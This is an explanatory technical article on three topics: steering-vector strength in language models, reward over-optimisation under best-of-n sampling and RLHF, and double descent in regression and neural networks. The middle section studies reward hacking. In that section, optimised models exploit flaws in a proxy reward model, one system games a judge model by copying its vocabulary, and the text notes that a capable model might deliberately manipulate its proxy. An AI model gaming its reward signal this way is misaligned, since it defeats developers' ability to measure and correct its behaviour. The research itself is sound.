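Other experiments suggest that mild steering does little damage. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that steering strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths damaged open-ended writing. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that steering towards several values at once lowered average fluency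 only slightly, from 4.16 to 3.98.

The quadratic formula stops working at large strengths because real language models contain normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, rescaling leaves almost nothing but v. Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on v but not on the prompt. Cross-entropy levels off because the model gives nearly the same probabilities for any prompt. In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, cross-entropy would keep rising.

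Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from measurements on a million tokens of web text that steering always hurts overall performance. Performance here means predicting ordinary text, so steering may still improve a model's results on a particular task.

### How much strength a model can bear

Fluency can collapse within a narrow range of strengths. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports a test on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using the same difference of averages. Increasing the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the score for expressing a concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04, while the concept score was still rising because the judge was finding concept-related words in incoherent text.

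The collapse isn't always so abrupt. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports steering a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, the questions first came closer to the target while staying fluent, and fluency deteriorated only at larger strengths. The method also matters. *Steerable by Design* also describes a model trained from the start to accept a concept as a setting. Raising that setting from 3 to 6 increased the model's concept score from 0.37 to 1.31, while the combined score fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. But the two tests used different models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

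In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (October 2026), Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues compared how strongly four models could be steered before they broke down. They built a sycophancy vector for each model from 100 pairs of answers, scaled it to length 1, and added it at three neighbouring layers with strengths from −6 to 30. Mistral 7B broke down at both −6 and 6. Llama 3.1 8B still worked at 6 but had broken down by 20, the next strength they tried. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini never broke down in this sense, although Phi's answers at high strengths mostly hit the length limit.

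A model may break down before steering has much effect. On questions of fact, Sharma and colleagues found that a strength of 2.5 made Mistral significantly more sycophantic according to all three judge models, while Llama showed no significant increase at 6. If some strength makes Llama more sycophantic on these questions and leaves its text intact, it probably lies in the untested range between 6 and 20.

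Shafran and Geva investigated what steering can change while the text stays fluent. They steered four models towards 50 concepts at strengths from 0.4 to 100 and recorded which tokens gained probability. When average fluency was still at 80% of the maximum, about 94.5% of the gain in probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Other tokens gained substantially only at strengths of 10 or more, when fluency was below 60%. Even then, this happened mainly in Llama and Mistral, while in Gemma and Qwen the gains still went to tokens that were already likely.

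Random directions gave the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes mainly from the context rather than from a badly chosen vector. Softmax explains part of the limit. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one half means raising its logit by about 14 relative to the others, and a push that large will probably disturb many other tokens too.

These strengths don't carry over from one experiment to another. Sharma and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, but the typical size of the residual stream differs between models, which may explain part of the gap between Mistral and Qwen. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly left their vectors at their natural length and used strengths up to 200. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a more comparable measure, the size of the push divided by the average size of the residual stream at that layer.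 The paper reports tests of ratios from 0.05 to 0.5, in which the most effective settings, strong pushes at middle layers, also made the text less coherent.

The number of tokens that receive the push matters too. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered only a random share of the tokens in a text. Repetition increased as that share grew, and the best steering strength tended to be higher when the share was smaller.

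### Where real models depart from the theory

The theory predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate at high strength. In the simplified model, the tokens with the largest m dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that this generally held in real models when they steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered earlier ones, because later layers transform the push before it reaches the logits. When they steered early layers, many of the tokens that peaked or dominated were unrelated to the concept.

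Treating a concept as a fixed set of words is another simplification. It works better for joy or mathematics than for lying, because a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words. Real contexts also mix several concepts, which the theory doesn't allow for.

A steering vector's effect depends on the context, which is the most serious departure from the simplified model. In that model, m_z is the same everywhere, so steering towards joy favours joyful tokens after any prompt. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in many contexts. In most of the models they tested, directions for the same concept in different contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A steering vector that was poorly aligned with the context could make the concept less likely. The steady rise in Theorem 3.6 is therefore not guaranteed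 for every prompt in a real model, even at low strength.

### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step rule. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the model has not clearly degenerated. The signs of degeneration are a few tokens taking almost all the probability, or output that hardly depends on the prompt. The developer then chooses the strength within that range that makes the concept appear most often while keeping the damage within a fixed limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

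The concept mostly becomes more common as α increases, so the second step will usually select the largest strength within the budget. The answer then depends mainly on how much damage the developer will accept. The rule still requires a sweep, as they acknowledge, but over a narrower range.

Other researchers do something similar, usually using a language model to score output quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the largest effect among strengths whose outputs score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and following the prompt. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a filter that discards any combination of layer and strength with a fluency score below 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

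Sometimes no single steering strength works for every example. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) gives a simple proof of this for diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Each example needs some minimum strength before steering reaches its target. If one example needs more than the largest strength that keeps every output coherent, any fixed strength will either fail on that example or make some output incoherent.

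A developer can also steer only some positions in the text instead of steering harder. Shafran and Geva used their formula to predict which positions would respond best, then steered only the top quarter. Compared with steering the same number of random positions, this improved a combined score for concept and fluency in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

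## Why does optimising a stand-in goal help first and hurt later?

People can't judge every answer a language model might give, so developers usually optimise the model against a stand-in for human judgement. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an automatic procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

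The reward model's score is the proxy reward, while the gold reward stands for what the developers want. The two mostly agree on ordinary answers, so raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward at first. With more optimisation, the proxy reward often keeps rising while the gold reward peaks and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

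### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Developers can optimise a proxy without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

KL divergence measures how far optimisation moves the output from the original model's. Researchers divide the probability of each answer under the optimised system by its probability under the original model, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the optimised system's answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed.

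The KL divergence for best-of-n has an exact formula if no two answers tie. An answer's rank, u, is the share of the model's answers with a lower proxy reward. The rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

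### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its score was defined as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

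With both methods, the gold reward averaged over many questions rose and then fell in a smooth curve, but on single questions it was erratic. For example, one question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" (gold reward 0.48). Given 30, it picked an answer about stirring liquid (−0.15), given 100, one about a tornado (−0.34), and given 30,000, a pothole (0.55). The proxy reward rose throughout, from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.95 for the pothole.

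Gao and colleagues summarised the averages with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β how quickly the losses catch up. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. It returns to zero at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. The curve is symmetrical in d but very lopsided in the number of answers, because it peaks at about 1,400 answers and returns to zero at about 200 billion.

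For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The peak gain is β times that distance, and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. This peak is much harder to locate than the best-of-n peak because it is more sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 20, whereas in the best-of-n formula halving β only doubles the distance. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

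Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy while β fell as the proxies grew. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the language model had less effect on where the peak occurred. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started higher and gained less.

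Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much the two methods optimise. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

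### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They fitted α and β to the part of each curve below 6 nats and report that the extended curves accurately predicted the new measurements. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because they chose the formula before the new measurements existed.

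Although n increased 60-fold, the test extended the range of d, the variable used in the formula, by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward would be 1.25 at n = 1,000 and 1.16 at n = 60,000. The choice of formula still matters over this range, because a straight line in d through the values at n = 1 and n = 10 would predict 2.4 at n = 60,000.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues also fitted it at low KL divergences and extended it to higher ones, but they had already seen the data at those higher divergences when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A straight line in d fitted poorly for best-of-n, and their fits underestimated the proxy reward at high KL divergence for both methods. They could therefore predict the gold reward, which rose and then fell,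 better than the proxy reward, which kept rising.

They advise caution in extrapolating further, because the trends could break if a more capable model deliberately manipulated the proxy. Their own models were too weak to do this. Their gold reward was also the output of a network, so the experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between what human labellers mark as better and what people actually want.

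### Why random error isn't enough

A noisy proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is X + Z, where X is its gold reward and Z is an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of s, the average gold reward is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is always positive, so answers with a higher proxy reward are better on average, however noisy the proxy is. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward and the rest is noise. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-n raises the average gold reward to 1.1 at n = 10, 2.3 at n = 1,000 and 3.0 at n = 60,000. The average proxy reward is twice as high each time, so it overstates the improvement, but increasing n never lowers the average gold reward.

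Gao and colleagues prove this formula and conclude that the fall in their own curves must have another cause. They expect most of the fall to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score answers by their length, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in that data. They observed overlong answers in other experiments but didn't test separately how much of the fall this explains.

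For best-of-n, the gold reward can fall only if higher-ranked answers are worse on average somewhere in the proxy's ranking. A small region is enough if it is at the top. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks the answers correctly, except that 1% contain some trick, unrelated to quality, that puts them above all the others. The table's middle column assumes that the proxy ranks the answers with the trick randomly among themselves, and the last column assumes that it ranks them by quality.

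| Answers drawn | Average quality, tricked answers in random order | Average quality, tricked answers ranked by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 175 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With 15 answers, usually none contains the trick, and best-of-n works well. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and in the middle column the result is no better than a random answer. Testing the proxy's accuracy on random pairs would give almost no warning of this, because it picks the better of two random answers 99% of the time.

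Because the damage comes from answers that were rare when the proxy was trained, developers can collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning formula to calculate the gain if developers do this k times over the same total distance. The gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they acknowledge that the result must fail once k is large enough.

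### Errors with heavy tails

Even random error that is independent of gold reward can make gold reward fall if very large errors are common enough. Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 6. If gold reward and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a gold reward of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a gold reward of 0 with an error of 6, because two moderately unusual values are more likely than one extreme value. If the errors instead follow the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, a gold reward of 0 with an error of 6 is about 24 times as likely as the even split. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly ordinary ones with huge errors, and as n grows, the average gold reward rises, peaks and falls back towards its starting value.

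A penalty on KL divergence may not prevent this. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy reward exceeds s is 1/s², so one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time has an average proxy reward of more than 100. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.13 nats, less than picking the better of two answers would produce. The other 99% of its output is unchanged, so if the high scores come from error, its gold reward has hardly changed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) for the result that RLHF can still end in reward hacking (a broader term for exploiting a proxy's mistakes) when the error is heavy-tailed.

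### How many times can the curve turn?

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that the inverted U is one of only four possible shapes. As optimisation increases, the gold reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the setting at the peak the hacking threshold. They state in Theorem 1 of the November 2025 text that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. The theorem covers several ways of choosing among sampled answers, including best-of-n.

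The theorem is false as stated. Quality in the last column of the table above meets all the theorem's conditions, but the average rises until n = 15, falls until about n = 175 and then rises again. The second rise happens because the proxy picks the best of the tricked answers once the sample contains several. With a gold reward of r(u) = 1 + sin(log(1 − u)) at rank u, the average keeps rising and falling forever. For all but the smallest n, it is close to 1 − 0.52 sin(log n + 0.30), with peaks near n = 82 and n = 44,000 and a low near n = 1,900.

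The proof misapplies a theorem of Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often a weighted average can change sign as the weights shift, but the function being averaged has to stay fixed. In the proof, that function also changes with n.

A weaker statement does hold, though it isn't in the paper. If r(u) is a smooth function giving the gold reward at rank u, integration by parts turns the best-of-n average into

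f(n) = r(1) − ∫ r′(u) uⁿ du

and its slope with respect to n is

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) (−log u) uⁿ du

For u between 0 and 1, −log u is positive, so r′(u)(−log u) has the same sign as r′(u). This product also doesn't depend on n. Karlin's theorem now applies, and f′ changes sign no more often than r′ does, so the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the gold reward has along the proxy's ranking. If the gold reward rises up to some rank and falls beyond it, the curve has at most one peak. That condition seems plausible for many reward models, but a developer has to check it.

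The paper's test for telling the four shapes apart also needs a correction. It predicts a rise and a fall whenever the gold reward increases at the bottom of the ranking and decreases at the top. But best-of-n starts at n = 1, and the average gold reward may already be past its peak there. For example, if the gold reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest fifth of the ranking and falls back to 0 over the rest, the average drops from 0.5 with one answer to 0.4 with two, and does not rise again as n increases.

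Optimising an imperfect proxy may not lower the gold reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n always picks the best one available. Wahi also reports a case in which the proxy reward rose and the gold reward stayed flat. After a change to a system's instructions, a judge model passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

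### Finding the best setting

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the hacking threshold. The developer scores a sample of answers with both the proxy and something closer to the gold reward, such as a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune then looks for the setting at which the slope of the gold reward is zero. For best-of-n, it solves

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

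In the last column of the table, this equation has one solution near n = 15 and another near n = 175, where quality is at its low point. A developer who relies on Theorem 1 could stop at the second solution by mistake. Computing the whole curve avoids this problem and needs no additional data.

HedgeTune can also tune a gentler method, soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). When λ is zero, each of the n answers is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

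In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built the fault into the proxy. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the gold reward except at the top of its range, where they made the gold reward fall as the proxy rose. This design ensured that the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. When the fault affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

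A second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a larger reward model called AlpacaRM. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the best n, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak without the fall. If raising the proxy's score lowers the gold reward from the start, the best λ is zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

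### What more comparisons buy

A reward model trained on more comparisons should support more optimisation before it misleads. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much more. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise the average gold reward by no more than

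σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The part with K explains the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. While K is the tighter limit, the largest possible gain is proportional to √K, which is d. The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question, and the best of m normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m).

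Because of this logarithm, adding data has little effect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in step with log(pM), since a smaller K misses possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The formula describes a plateau, though. The proof that a gain of this order is achievable sets each answer's proxy reward to its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average gold reward then equals the average proxy reward however the answers are chosen, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the average gold reward. The logic is the same as in Good's theorem, where the best possible use of information never does harm on average. The average gold reward can fall only if the proxy makes less than the best possible use of the comparisons.

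Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M by training proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded only the highest gold reward reached with up to 8,192 answers per question, so the results don't show how the reward falls after its peak.

For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M accounted for 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. The predicted form, √(log M), fitted significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies. When the gold model's labels included random errors, the predicted form accounted for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, less than the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract.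 With these labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth but only weakly support the square root.

### Other kinds of proxy

The peak still appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such algorithms on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models wrote summaries, and GPT-4 judged how often they beat human-written ones.

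For all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose limits on KL divergence, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model started to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The win rates therefore support an inverted U but don't show which formula is right, and the two formulas can predict a return to zero at very different points.

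Developers also use language models as judges, which read two answers and write out which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges for creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. The researchers then trained language models on each judge's verdicts and rated the resulting stories with Elo scores, which rank competitors by their wins against one another.

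When a 4-billion-parameter model learned from the verdicts of a trained reasoning judge of the same size, its gold Elo score rose to a peak of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. That was below the 542 of a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge, although the trained judge had produced the higher peak. The effect of changing a setting did not always reverse within the range tested. Progressively loosening the limit on KL divergence, up to 50-fold, raised the peak gold score with one small exception.

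The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Both results fit the example of the tricked answers, where accuracy on ordinary pairs was only weakly related to the results of strong optimisation. They could also reflect the choice of gold judge, which answers directly and may favour the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from the direct judge's model in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the direct judges' advantage.

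## Can a larger model, more data or longer training make things worse?

Yes, researchers have found cases where each of the three made results worse. Extra weights, data or training time would do no harm if developers left them unused, but standard training procedures fit all the data with all the weights for as long as the developer lets them run.

### A peak in linear regression

The best-understood case is double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows. The peak appears even in linear regression, where it has an exact formula.

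Suppose a researcher has n examples, each with p features and an outcome y. The features are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ². The researcher estimates the true weights, β, by least squares, choosing the weights β̂ that minimise the squared error on the n examples. On new examples, the average squared error is σ² plus the squared distance between β̂ and β.

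Let X be the table of features, with n rows and p columns, and let ε be the noise in the n outcomes. When p is smaller than n, least squares gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The average squared distance from β is therefore σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each entry is 1 divided by the squared length of whatever part of one column the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. That part has n − p + 1 dimensions to vary in, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom averages 1/(k − 2), so each entry averages 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up all p entries gives the error due to noise, or variance:

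σ²p/(n − p − 1)

When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Rows and columns now swap roles in the calculation. There are n entries to add, one for each example, and each averages 1/(p − n − 1), so the variance is

σ²n/(p − n − 1)

With n = 100, the variance rises from 1.0σ² at p = 50 to 10σ² at p = 90 and 98σ² at p = 98. The average variance is infinite when p is 99, 100 or 101. It then falls to 11σ² at p = 110 and 1.0σ² at p = 200.

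At the interpolation point, the number of features p equals the number of examples n, and the model has just enough features to fit every example exactly. Only one set of weights fits the examples, including their noise, and those weights are often very large. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the smallest of them are modest.

Besides variance, two other things contribute to the error. Beyond the interpolation point, n examples give information about β in only n of its p directions. The fitted weights are zero in the other directions, so the fit loses, on average, a share 1 − n/p of the squared length of β, which is the bias term. If the model leaves out features that affect y, their effect acts as extra noise and adds to σ².

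*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) combines these pieces in a formula, extending one that Breiman and Freedman had derived for p up to n. In one of the paper's examples, 100 features matter, the researcher has 40 data points, β has a squared length of 1, and σ² is 0.04. The table shows the formula's results for two ways of adding features. In the last column, the researcher is assumed to know which features are most useful, and the squared weight of the j-th best is proportional to 1/j².

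| Features used | Error, features in random order | Error, most useful features first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, each one up to the interpolation point increases the error. A researcher who stopped at 38 features would conclude that using none is best, although using all 100 gives the lowest error in the column. When the most useful features are added first, the error is lowest with 14.

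The error in the last column also changes direction more often than the name "double descent" suggests. After the peak, it falls until about 53 features and then rises again. *Multiple Descent* (2020) describes a setting in which the choice of random features controls the shape of the curve.

### The same peak when data grows

The same formulas apply when the number of examples changes instead of the number of features. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) kept 1,000 features and varied the number of examples, with β of length 1 and σ² = 0.01. The table gives the error in excess of σ². The middle column follows from the formulas above, and the last column closely approximates the error for models of this size with a tuned penalty on large weights.

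| Examples | Least squares | With a tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With least squares, a straight line through the first two rows predicts an error of 0.03 at 990 examples. The actual error is 1.11, which is higher than the error with no data.

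Each new example reduces the bias because it provides information about β in one more direction. But as the number of examples approaches 1,000, a new one lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover. Only a small component of it lies in a new direction, and the weights along that direction have to become very large to fit the example exactly.

The penalty in the last column is λ times the sum of the squared weights, a method called ridge regression. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that the best λ in this setting is pσ² divided by the squared length of β, whatever the number of examples. Here that is 10. The excess error is then the average of

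Σ σ²/(γᵢ² + λ)

where the γᵢ, the singular values of X, measure how strongly the examples cover each direction. Without λ, a direction with tiny coverage would make one term enormous. Adding an example can't lower any of the singular values, so no term can grow, and the error never rises.

They prove a similar result for model size and show that, with any penalty larger than the best one, error doesn't rise as data is added. A researcher who is unsure of the best penalty can therefore avoid the peak by choosing one that is too large, though the model will be somewhat less accurate. The proofs require independent features with equal variance, and the paper includes a counterexample with unusual data in which error still rises even with the best penalty. In experiments, tuning the penalty also removed the peak for some image-recognition networks.

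### Double descent in neural networks

Researchers described such peaks long before they became well known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and colleagues with early theory and Duin with the first such curves on real-world data. Belkin and others named the pattern in 2018. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then found it in neural networks of the time that classified small photographs or translated sentences.

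A neural network has no simple equivalent of p = n, the point where a linear model has as many parameters as training examples. "Deep Double Descent" therefore defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Larger networks and longer training both raise this number. The paper proposes that raising it can increase test error when it is close to the number of training examples, but reduces test error when it is well below or well above. The proposal is informal, because the paper sets the threshold for "almost no error" at 10% by rule of thumb and cannot specify how wide the harmful range is.

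In their experiments, mislabelled training examples made the peak stronger. With correct labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the error only levelled off as networks grew past the interpolation point. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the photographs, the error rose to a peak and then fell. A peak appeared without deliberate mislabelling on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and in translation.

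More data usually lowered the error, but it also moved the peak in error towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. For translation models of some sizes, this shift outweighed the usual improvement, and training on 18,000 examples gave worse results than training on 4,000. For image networks near the peak, the two effects cancelled out, and four times as much data made no difference.

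On the same mislabelled photographs, the effect of longer training depended on the size of the network. Small networks kept improving. The error of medium-sized networks fell and then rose, so it was best to stop training early. In large networks, the error fell, rose and fell again, sometimes ending lower than its first low point.

Most of these reversals disappeared when the researchers stopped each training run at its best point. They found one setting in which error still peaked at an intermediate model size, and none in which more data still made the model worse. A developer can therefore avoid most of these reversals by keeping the best saved copy of each model.

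We can infer little from these experiments about the initial training of today's large language models. Developers typically train on most of the text only once or a few times, so the models never come close to fitting all of it without error. Under the hypothesis, they are well below the interpolation point, where a larger model should help. The experiments could be more relevant to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, because a large model may be able to fit them all.

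### More data can do harm far from the peak

Having many more examples than weights avoids double descent, but error can still rise as data is added. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner monotone if one more training example never raises its expected loss, averaged over all the training sets it might receive. They prove that simple linear models are not monotone under three standard losses: squared error, absolute error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. For any number of examples, however large, there is some data source for which adding another example beyond that number raises the expected loss.

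One of their set-ups has a single weight, w. The outcome is always 1, and the input is either 0.1 or 1. The model predicts w times the input, so w = 10 fits an input of 0.1 exactly, and w = 1 fits an input of 1. Suppose one example in 10,000 has an input of 1. The expected squared loss is 0.0082 after one training example and 0.0101 after 99, a rise of 23%. With unlimited data, it falls to 0.0080.

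The loss rises because a larger training set is more likely to contain one of the rare examples. A single rare example among 98 ordinary ones lowers w from 10 to about 5.5, which makes the predictions wrong for nearly every new case. Among thousands of ordinary examples, a single rare one has little effect. Moving the ordinary input closer to zero and making the rare example rarer can shift the peak in the loss to arbitrarily large training sets.

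Double descent can't explain this rise, because the model has one weight and 99 examples. Optimising a proxy can't explain it either, because the researchers judged the model by the same loss it minimised in training. It can be hard to guess which learners are affected. For example, fitting a normal distribution to bounded data is monotone when only the mean is unknown, but not when only the variance is.

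Good's theorem still holds, because minimising the average loss on the training set is not the best possible use of the data. Someone who knew that only one example in 10,000 was of the rare kind would give the rare example in the training set much less weight than this method does.

General methods can remove such reversals. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposes training a new model whenever more data arrives, but switching to it only if it does significantly better than the current one on separate validation data. With high probability, the error then never rises. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that in experiments the monotone version sometimes learned more slowly, because it rejects some new models that are slightly better.

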